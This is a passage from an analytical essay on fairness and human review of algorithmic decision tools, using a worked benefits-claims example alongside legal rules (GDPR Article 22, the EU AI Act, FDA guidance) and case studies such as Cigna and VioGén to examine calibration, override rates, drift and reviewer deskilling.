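Long also argues that equalising false positive rates could hurt the group it was meant to protect. If a high risk score led to a cash payment instead of jail, equalising the rates would mean setting a higher bar for Black defendants, because more of them have high scores. Miscalibration, by contrast, can make a judge in effect apply a lower risk threshold to Black defendants. If a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, a judge who detained everyone with an 8 would be mistaken in 20% of the white defendants'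 cases and 40% of the Black defendants' cases.

Error rates may still matter. Long argues against requiring them to be equal across groups, but accepts that people can complain when a procedure exposes them to more risk of error than necessary. Using a needlessly inaccurate model can therefore wrong people even if the model is calibrated and treats every group alike. Long also thinks that a false detention may do more harm in a community that already has many, which would justify a higher threshold for detention there.

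Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that equal predictive accuracy concerns what an official should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what the official does. A difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness, because the data may be biased or the model may be adding to an earlier injustice. But the difference is not unfair in itself, since different base rates can also cause it.

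In the earlier example of two groups of claimants, one calibrated score and one threshold produced a false positive rate that was four times the false negative rate in group A and a quarter of it in group B. Under Hellman's approach, the office would ask why 40% of A's claims contained errors compared with 20% of B's, and whether past caseworkers had checked A more closely.

Hellman's distinction between belief and action suits decision support, where the model supplies a belief and a person acts on it. But the two are less separate than Hellman suggests, because a judge who acts on miscalibrated scores will treat people unequally without meaning to. An evaluator should test the scores for calibration and the final decisions for unfair treatment, and treat unequal error rates in the model as a warning that those decisions may be unfair.

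### Who loses when a score is wrong

In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2021) argue that calibration matters for fairness in some uses but not others. They equate unfairness with discrimination, which they define as treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group. Unless the motive is hostility or contempt, such treatment counts as discrimination only if many acts of the same kind also leave that group worse off.

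In their first case, Ann and Bob use a service that estimates the chance that they will enjoy a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If the chance of enjoying a film is *p*, watching it has an expected value of

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

They should therefore watch whenever *p* is above one half. If the films' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule gives an average benefit of 1/4 per film offered, and no other rule does better.

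The service's scores are calibrated for Ann and all other women who use it, but not for Bob, who does not know this. Suppose the service overstates every chance for men by 20 percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%. Bob will then watch any film with a true chance above 30%, and his average benefit will fall from 0.25 to 0.21. Loi and Heitz conclude that the service discriminates against men.

A distorted score would do Bob no harm if it always fell on the correct side of one half. But users differ in what else they could do with the evening. Someone who could instead read a book they value at 0.5 should watch only if *p* is above 75%, so a score that is reliable around one half may still mislead them.

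Equal error rates would not remove the unfairness. Suppose men and women watch the same number of films they should have skipped, but the men had about a 10% chance of enjoying each one and the women about a 40% chance. If a film is worth 1 when enjoyed and −1 when not, the men lose 0.8 per film on average and the women 0.2.

In the second case, a judge uses a label of high or low risk to decide which prisoners to release on parole. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each person kept in prison who would not have reoffended, and no harm otherwise. They argue that neither sex is worse off if the false positive rate is the same for men and women. The judge can equalize the rates by starting from a calibrated score and using a different threshold for each sex, but the resulting labels will not be calibrated between the sexes.

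An invented example with 100 men and 100 women shows how this works.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **Would not reoffend, kept in prison** | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| **Would reoffend, kept in prison** | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| **"High risk" labels that are correct** | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

Loi and Heitz discuss a case in which a "high risk" label is much stronger evidence that a man will reoffend than that a woman will, yet men and women who would not reoffend have the same chance of staying in prison. They conclude that a lack of calibration is not always unfair.

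Whether the judge's errors harm women and men equally depends on which people are compared. The judge wrongly keeps 16 of the 100 women in prison but only 10 of the 100 men, so the average woman in the whole group suffers more harm. The harms are equal only among people who would not reoffend. Long would add that the judge keeps some women in prison at a level of risk at which a man would be released. Loi and Heitz accept that other ways of counting harm may lead to other requirements.

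The judge's decisions follow the labels exactly, so in practice they are fully automated. If the judge sometimes overrode the labels, equal error rates in the labels would not guarantee equal error rates in the decisions.

The two cases differ in whom a mistake harms. Bob wastes his own evening, so he has a reason to notice that the scores are poor, and he is free to stop using them. A caseworker who trusts a bad score loses nothing when the office suspends a valid claim. The claimant bears the loss and can neither see the score nor choose another adviser for the caseworker.

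A caseworker who decides claims with a model's advice needs calibrated scores to decide well. But a calibrated model can still give the caseworker no help in telling sound claims from erroneous ones, and wrong decisions harm the claimant whether or not the scores were calibrated. Human review therefore makes calibration more important without making error rates less important.

### Fairness as a property of the whole system

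Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that much of this debate makes a category error by looking for fairness in the algorithm rather than in the whole decision-making system. On this view, what matters is how people fare, which depends on the institution, its staff and its appeals process as well as on the model. The model's statistics are often a poor guide to those outcomes.

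Hiring software is one of Narayanan's examples. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists found that one tool gave the same video a much higher score when they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. Such a tool could treat every race and sex equally and still demean applicants by making their prospects depend on how well they cater to its scoring. Employers also use these tools mostly for low-paid jobs, a disparity that no audit of a single tool would reveal.

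A model can also pass every statistical test of fairness and still serve an unjust purpose. Narayanan cites a survey by Stevenson and Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify people who pose that much risk. If so, equalizing a bail tool's false positive rates would not fix the main injustice, which is jailing people whose risk is too low to justify it.

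Narayanan is right that a good model cannot make a bad institution fair, and the Kentucky and Allegheny studies show how much staff can change the effects of a score. But an office still has to test each part of its system. If 81 valid claims are suspended, the remedy depends on whether the model wrongly flagged too many claims, managers allowed too little time for review, or caseworkers ignored the payslips.

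The parts also need separate tests so that someone is responsible for each. If only the whole system could be judged fair or unfair, the vendor could blame the caseworkers, the caseworkers could blame their workload, and managers could blame the vendor. A company that makes a car's brakes is responsible if they fail, even though testing the brakes alone cannot show that the car is safe. Likewise, a vendor can be responsible for the model's calibration and its error rates at the agreed threshold, while managers are responsible for the choice of threshold and the time allowed for each file. Narayanan allows for such tests by treating statistical measures as diagnostics that can reveal a problem in the system, but never as constraints it must satisfy.

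### When review shields a weak model

Human review may even make matters worse. People might refuse to let a weak model decide cases alone but accept it once an agency promises that a person will check every decision. If the checks catch few errors, the promise keeps the model in use while preventing little of the harm. When a mistake comes to light, the blame falls on the reviewer who approved the decision.

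In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. In her account, this protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by taking the force of a crash.

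Narayanan describes vendors who sell tools by promising full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring that a human always make the final decision. The law can encourage this if it requires a human reviewer without specifying how to judge the quality of the review. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* finds this gap in European data protection law.

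A plan for unemployment claims in Nevada shows how review could become a formality. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an AI system would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a ruling. A human referee who agreed would sign the ruling, while one who disagreed would have to revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee could hardly read a long transcript in five minutes, and agreeing would be much easier than disagreeing.

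Cursory review can be better than no review. With it, the benefits office causes 123 units of harm, slightly less than with full automation or unaided caseworkers. But cursory review does damage if it stops the office from choosing something better. Suppose that the public would not have accepted the present model without a reviewer, and that the office would have bought the better model, with only 30 false flags, instead. That model causes 70 units of harm under full automation, so the reassurance from cursory review would add 53 units of harm. Whether review delays reform in this way is an empirical question that is hard to answer.

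Under cursory review, caseworkers suspend 81 valid claims, and each suspension has a caseworker's name on it. It is fair to blame a caseworker who had evidence against the flag, enough time to read it and the authority to reject the flag. This includes a caseworker who ignored payslips in the file, but not one whose managers allowed two minutes per file. Blaming the caseworker who ignored the payslips does not excuse the managers, since several people can be at fault for the same mistake.

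Officials can also shift blame onto the model. Just as a low score may have shielded lenient judges in Virginia, an official who can say "the model recommended it" has less to fear from a harsh mistake. If the vendor blames the reviewer and the reviewer blames the model, the claimant may have nobody to hold responsible.

### The value of a human decision

Some people think a human decision is worth having even if it is no more accurate than a machine's. They argue that someone who may lose their income or freedom is owed a hearing, reasons and a decision-maker who can answer for the result, and that only a person can provide these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument by Eggert that machines are not bound by moral duties and cannot appreciate the moral side of what they do. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about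 people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so the flaws of human judgment are not enough to justify handing these decisions to machines.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) discusses a case that makes human review appealing. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

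Yet Huq doubts that such cases support a general right to a human decision, and examines four possible grounds for one.

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population.
- They might let people take part and receive reasons.
- They might be better reasoned and more attentive to the individual.
- Machine decisions might have bad effects on the rest of society.

Huq finds that none of these justifies a general right. Human and machine decisions are also harder to separate than they seem, because people design the machines and choose how to use them. Huq therefore treats the question as one of when people are involved rather than whether they are.

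Insisting on human judgment can also make decisions worse. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes and returned to human decisions, which found such pipes at a far lower rate. Huq would prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises the aim as better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

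Huq's conclusion concerns a general right to a human decision, so having a person decide could still be valuable in particular cases. Few people would want a machine to decide alone whether to remove a child from its parents, even if it made slightly fewer mistakes than a person. The case for a human decision is weaker for a routine check on a benefit claim.

When the benefits office uses the better model, whose remaining false flags are hard to recognise, human review causes 13 more units of harm per 1,000 claims than full automation. Honest claimants suffer three fewer wrongful suspensions, but the office wrongly pays eight more claims, which accounts for the added harm. A taxpayer might reasonably accept that harm in return for a person hearing each case before the office stops a payment.

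The claimant must actually get a hearing, however, and a caseworker who signs a flag without speaking to the claimant does not provide one. The person who decides must also give the reasons. Under Nevada's plan, the AI system would supply the analysis, and a referee with five minutes might be unable to defend it. The caseworkers who review requests for Universal Credit advances make their own decisions, but they do not know that a model made the referrals, so they cannot tell claimants why it selected them.

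People can also provide a hearing and reasons at other points in the process. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed on all its justifications, from accuracy to dignity, and proposes involving people before, after and above the loop. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge an AI decision, modelled on due process. Appeals would provide both and take far less staff time than reviewing every flag. But they put the burden on claimants, and those who lack money, time or confidence may give up even when they are right.

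### What changes under full automation

Full automation gives two identical files the same result, but under human review the result can depend on who opens the file. Consistency is part of fairness, and Kentucky's uneven response to its bail law shows the harm that inconsistency can cause. But a fixed model also applies its rule to cases its designers never imagined, and it continues to do so until someone retrains it. A human reviewer can reconsider the policy as soon as such a case comes up.

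Human reviewers can use discretion only if their institution lets them. Narayanan describes a Facebook moderator who saw a caption that compared a Black child to a pet. The moderator had no more discretion than a machine and could not persuade a manager to remove the post, apparently because the rules did not cover insults made by combining a picture with words.

Automation can also repeat one mistake across many people and institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an argument by Creel and Hellman with a borrower called Jamila. Several people of that name in a bank's data happened to have defaulted, so the bank's model learns to reject applicants with that name. Creel and Hellman do not consider one arbitrary rejection a moral problem in itself, but if every lender uses the same model, Jamila cannot borrow from anyone.

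Error rates do not measure whether different lenders wrongly reject the same people. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject one creditworthy applicant in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will reject about one creditworthy applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same model and so make the same mistakes, all five will reject one in ten.

When lenders use the same model, human review can keep them from all rejecting the same wrongly flagged applicant, but only if the reviewers think for themselves. Suppose five lenders each have their own reviewers, who judge independently of those at the other lenders. If the reviewers are careful and let a third of false flags stand, all five lenders would reject a wrongly flagged applicant in about 0.4% of cases. If the reviewers are cursory and let 90% stand, that rises to about 59%. In practice, careful reviewers would do less well than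 this, because some applicants look risky to everyone.

It is less clear whether automated decisions or human-reviewed ones are easier to challenge. An automated system applies a recorded rule, so one successful challenge can expose a fault and lead the office to correct it for everyone, but only if someone hears the challenge. Narayanan notes that agencies have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud based on flawed data, with no chance to appeal, and that one such system led to the resignation of the Dutch government. Human review at least gives people someone to complain to, but the complaint may affect only that reviewer's decision. If an appeal restores one claimant's payment and the office doesn't trace the mistake back to the model, the model can still flag the next claimant for the same bad reason.

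### The same model with a careful and a cursory reviewer

More than half of the benefits model's flags are false. The views differ on what the office should conclude from this, depending on how its caseworkers behave.

| View | Careful review | Cursory review |
|---|---|---|
| **A score is only evidence** | The model is acceptable, and caseworkers answer for 30 wrongful suspensions | The model is still acceptable, and caseworkers answer for 81 |
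| **Review shifts the weight to calibration** | The model is acceptable if its scores are calibrated | The model's error rates matter again, because its flags in effect decide |
| **Fairness belongs to the whole system** | It depends on the results, the appeals process and the alternatives | The system may be unfair even if the model passes an audit |
| **Review can shield a weak model** | The danger is smaller, but the office should still look for a better model | Review may be worse than open automation if it keeps the model in use or puts the blame on staff |
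| **A human decision has its own value** | Some loss of accuracy is acceptable if claimants get a hearing and reasons | A signature without a hearing has none of this value |

The main weakness of treating a score as only evidence is that it leads to the same judgment of the model in both columns, even though a vendor who knows that caseworkers accept nine false flags in ten also knows how those flags will affect claimants.

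Careful review does not fully excuse the model's errors either. It leaves 30 wrongful suspensions and 20 errors that nobody looked for, and it makes 60 honest claimants prove their case. If the office could buy a more accurate model at a reasonable price, those claimants could fairly ask why it had not.

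## Checking that the review is real once the system is in use

The benefits office could pass every test at launch, but its reviews could still become cursory once the queue grows or managers ask for more files an hour. Wrongful suspensions would then rise from 30 to 81 per 1,000 claims, even though the model and the written procedure stayed the same. The arrangement might also no longer legally count as decision support, because several legal tests depend on what the reviewer actually does.

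### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A reviewer's signature at the end of the process does not by itself exempt a decision from this restriction. The European Data Protection Board wants a reviewer with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", in a passage that Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) quotes. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) says reviewers should also not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links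 an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has applied the article to organisations that only supply a score. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and a person whom a lender had turned down. SCHUFA maintained that it merely sent information to its customers, who made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

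That ruling rested on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court also wanted to protect people's right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, which they might have lost if the score had counted only as preparation for the bank's decision.

By the same reasoning, the caseworkers' behaviour could determine the legal status of the benefits model's flags. Under cursory review, 160 of the 170 flags (94%) end in suspension, compared with 102 (60%) under careful review. The Court set no percentage, but 94% is close to "almost all".

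The rate at which caseworkers follow a model's flags cannot by itself show whether they reviewed them. If 98% of the flags were correct, caseworkers who checked each one thoroughly would still follow nearly all of them.

### What the reviewer must be able to do

According to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), Britain's rewritten version of Article 22 took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, including a way to contest the result and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". The *Data Protection Act 2018* uses the same phrase in its rules for law enforcement, and requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision came from profiling.

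Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome,
- be able to influence the outcome,
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision,
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and
- take the relevant data into account.

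The ICO expects this for every decision and advises organisations to record how the person took part. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain automated. The draft lists approving a benefit, as well as refusing one, among decisions with a legal effect, so the benefits office appears to be making solely automated decisions when it pays the 830 claims without opening the file. Checking a random tenth of those claims would leave the decisions on the rest automated.

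The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as under consultation, with a statutory code on AI to follow. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) still lists an article on what to expect from that code.

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of those using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Only 1% of UK businesses reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO takes this as a sign that many systems keep some human involvement, but it also notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support". An organisation could honestly use that label even if its reviewers were cursory, so the survey doesn't establish how much of the checking would find an error.

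California's original proposal covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, which would have included much decision support. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency narrowed this to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, to focus on riskier uses and make compliance simpler.

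A business is now exempt from California's rules on automated decision-making if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules cover decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and health care, according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025). The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decision-making. California's privacy law generally does not apply to government agencies, so it would not cover a public benefits office.

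Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls "automation bias", and disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

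These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for such uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date in *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

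The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether a clinician could review the software's advice, but not whether anyone does. Software that advises clinicians is excluded from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, must support a health professional's decisions, and must let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The current version of the guidance, dated 29 January 2026, is listed as final but is not legally binding.

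The FDA considers independent review unlikely when time is short. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but would regulate the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

The FDA's reason is that automation bias increases under time pressure, and it cites one paper from 2004 to support this. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the paper predates widespread smartphone use and that physicians make urgent decisions all the time. The pathology experiment provides newer but limited support for the FDA's claim, since time pressure led experts to give the model's estimate more weight.

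These rules all cover the conditions for review, such as authority, training, information and time, but none sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A well-trained caseworker with full authority to reject a flag could still accept nine out of ten false flags, and only an audit of the results would reveal it.

### What an override rate can hide

An override rate is easy to collect but can mislead in both directions. The benefits office knows from independent investigations that 90 of its 170 flags are false. If caseworkers override 5% of flags, they reject about nine. Even if all nine were false, at least 81 false flags would still lead to suspension, so the catch rate would be at most 10%. An override rate this low is a sign of cursory review.

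A rate of 53% looks ideal, since 53% of the flags are false. But the caseworkers may have rejected the wrong ones.

| | Flags rejected | False flags rejected (of 90) | Correct flags rejected (of 80) | Harm at a cost ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cursory review** | 10 (6%) | 9 | 1 | 123 |
| **Careful review** | 68 (40%) | 60 | 8 | 86 |
| **Perfect review** | 90 (53%) | 90 | 0 | 40 |
| **Rejecting 90 flags at random** | 90 (53%) | 48 | 42 | 166 |

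Rejecting flags at random does more harm than full automation, which causes 130 units. If *f* is the share of flags that are false, *c* the catch rate and *d* the share of correct flags that reviewers dismiss, then

override rate = *fc* + (1 − *f*)*d*.

For careful review, the override rate is 0.53 × 0.67 + 0.47 × 0.10, or 40%. An office that knows only *f* and the override rate cannot work out *c* and *d*, because many combinations of the two give the same rate.

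Planted cases directly measure how often caseworkers catch the model's false flags. The office takes closed claims whose true status it has established and puts them into the queue as if the model had just flagged them. Some should be correct flags, because caseworkers who expected only planted mistakes could score well by rejecting every flag. The office also has to intercept the decisions so that no claimant loses a payment because of the test. If caseworkers caught 67 of 100 planted false flags, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would be about 58% to 76%.

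The formula also provides a check on the test. If caseworkers catch 67% of planted false flags and dismiss 10% of planted correct ones, they should override about 40% of flags in ordinary work. If they override only 10%, either almost all the model's flags have become correct or the caseworkers are treating the planted files differently, perhaps because they recognise them.

### Time, authority and appeals

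Time per case can show that a review did not happen, but not that it did. If it takes at least three minutes to read the payslips, a caseworker who confirms a flag in 20 seconds has not read them. The office should look at the whole spread of times, because an average can hide rushed reviews. A caseworker who spends half an hour on each of 20 files and one minute on each of the other 150 averages more than four minutes per file. The log should also record which documents the caseworker opened, since a file can stay open on the screen while the caseworker is away.

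An auditor should also find out what happens to reviewers who disagree with the model. Suppose a caseworker has to spend ten extra minutes explaining each rejected flag, so that careful review of a batch takes almost 40 hours instead of 28. If managers still allow only 28, caseworkers can save the most time by accepting more flags. The auditor should compare the steps needed to accept and to reject a flag, count how often supervisors reverse an override, and ask staff in confidence whether anyone has ever got into trouble for rejecting many flags.

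Reversals on appeal don't reliably show how many suspensions were wrongful. Under cursory review, 81 of the office's 160 suspensions are wrongful. Suppose eight of those claimants appeal and win, while two claimants whose suspensions were correct appeal and lose. The office could report that it reversed only 5% of its suspensions, and a critic could reply that 80% of appeals succeeded, but neither figure is close to the 51% of suspensions that were wrongful.

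Nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received, so appeals also can't be used to find missed errors. They are most useful for finding out why a decision was wrong. The office should trace every reversal back to the flag, the file and the reviewer's stated reason, and look for other claims with the same fault.

### Three reviews with very few overrides

Poland introduced a system in 2014 that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. The labour ministry had presented the system as a tool to support clerks, who would have the final say and could change the profile the computer chose. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that clerks changed it in 0.58% of cases.

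The low rate alone does not prove that the review was nominal, because nobody had established how many profiles were wrong. But a short questionnaire is unlikely to have put more than 99% of people in the right group, and clerks mentioned a lack of time and a fear of repercussions from superiors. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the rules on what data it used should have been in a statute, not because of the quality of the clerks' review. The government abolished the scheme in 2019.

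At the US health insurer Cigna, the time doctors spent on each case suggested that they were not really reviewing it. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) reports that the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was on a list of those the company accepted for the procedure, and was not a predictive model.

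Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the checks did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. That may justify automating the match, but it does not show that a doctor assessed each claim. Cigna had also expected only about 5% of people to appeal such a denial, so a low number of reversals would have been weak evidence that the denials were sound.

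Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. The New York Times article *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her.* (Satariano and Pifarré, 2024) reports that officers accept VioGén's score about 95% of the time. Officials replied that police are trained to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it. The article also credits the system with helping to reduce repeat attacks.

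A 5% override rate would be strong evidence that the review is failing in the benefits office, where more than half of the flags are false. For VioGén, the same rate is ambiguous without an estimate of how often the scores are wrong. The article reports that 55 of 98 women in a review of killings had been scored as negligible or low risk, but this is not an error rate. Most women in the system receive low scores, so even a good model would give low scores to some of those later killed. To judge the officers' review, Spain would need to know how often they raise a score that is too low, which it could measure with planted cases.

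### Drift and the loss of skill

A model can become less accurate without anyone changing it, which engineers call drift. The mix of claims may change, or a new benefit rule may mean that a large deposit no longer suggests undeclared income.

A steady override rate can mean that review is getting worse. If erroneous claims fall from 100 to 50 per 1,000, as in the earlier example, 95 of the model's 135 flags (70%) are false. Caseworkers who are as careful as before will reject about half of the flags, up from 40%. If the override rate stays at 40% and they still dismiss a tenth of the correct flags, the share of false flags they catch must have fallen from 67% to about 53%.

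To detect drift, the office should have investigators check a random sample of all claims, flagged and unflagged, without seeing the model's output. It should not rely on caseworkers to notice drift, since most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not report that the AI was getting worse. If the office investigated 50 claims from each batch, it would find about 100 errors after 20 batches at the original base rate, enough for a rough check of calibration. If the rules changed suddenly, it would need a larger sample straight away.

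Reviewers' skill can also fade. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. It compares colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with those performed without AI in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

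The fall is worrying, but the study was observational, and something else may have changed between the two periods. Even colonoscopies with AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, lower than the earlier rate without AI, so perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures, although doctors may quickly get used to waiting for the software to mark something.

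The benefits office can test for the same problem by regularly hiding the model's output on a random set of files. In the earlier test, caseworkers judged 75% of flagged claims correctly before they saw the flags. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 65%, the office would need about 330 decisions on flagged claims with the flags hidden in each period, and more if a few caseworkers made most of them. Hiding the output also gives staff practice in deciding without the model.

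### Retraining on the model's own influence

Offices often retrain a model on recent cases to correct drift. If the new training data record what caseworkers decided, they also contain the old model's mistakes. Under cursory review, the records label 160 flagged claims as erroneous, although 81 of these are sound, and all 830 unflagged claims as sound, although 20 contain an error. The old model therefore looks excellent when it is tested against these records.

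| | Measured against caseworkers' decisions | Measured against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **Flags that are correct** | 160 of 170 (94%) | 80 of 170 (47%) |
| **False positive rate** | 10 of 840 (1%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| **False negative rate** | 0 of 160 (0%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

A new model trained on these records would learn to copy the old one. Its test results would look just as good, because the test data would contain the same wrong labels. Careful review would correct many of the false flags in the data but none of the 20 missed errors, since no caseworker opened those files.

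The claims that the office investigates at random are a better source of labels, because neither the model nor the caseworkers determined which claims were investigated or what the investigators concluded. There may be too few of them to train a model, but the office can use them to test one. It should also record which version of the model scored each claim and whether the caseworker saw the score. Otherwise, nobody could later separate independent judgements from those the model had influenced.

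### When to withdraw the reviewer, the model or both

The office should decide before launch which results would make it stop using the system, and who has the authority to stop it. The right response depends on what the alternatives would achieve under current conditions. The following figures assume that the model and the caseworkers keep the same error rates when erroneous claims become half as common.

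| Harm at a cost ratio of 2 | 100 errors per 1,000 claims | 50 errors per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful review** | 86 | 60 |
| **Cursory review** | 123 | 107 |
| **Unaided caseworkers** | 132 | 106 |
| **Full automation** | 130 | 115 |
| **Paying every claim** | 200 | 100 |

At the original base rate, any of the four kinds of screening is better than paying every claim, but at the lower rate only careful review is better. If the office cannot restore careful review, for example by allowing more time per file, it should withdraw both the model and the caseworkers' routine check. It should still investigate a random sample of claims, because claimants might become less careful or honest if they learned that nobody was checking, and the base rate could rise again.

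Withdrawing the reviewer makes sense when review adds harm and attempts to improve it have failed. With the better model described earlier, for example, weak review raised the harm from 70 units to 83. The office could withdraw the reviewer only if the law allows full automation, and it would have to tell claimants that their decisions are automated and give them a real chance to respond and appeal. It might still keep the reviewer if claimants were getting a proper hearing, but having a person's name on the decision would not be reason enough.

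The office should stop using the model if people decide better without it, or if the law requires a person to decide and the office cannot get its staff to review the flags properly. It should also stop if the model was built to predict the wrong outcome, since neither retraining nor better review would fix that. If only the calibration has worsened, the office should usually recalibrate the scores first. If the model is suspending many valid claims in the meantime, the office should stop acting on its flags until it has recalibrated the scores.

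Withdrawing the model also requires a workable alternative. Screening every claim unaided would take caseworkers about six times as long as reviewing the flags. The figures for unaided caseworkers hold only if staff can still screen claims as well as they did before the model arrived. An office that has not kept testing staff without the model would find out whether they can only after switching it off.
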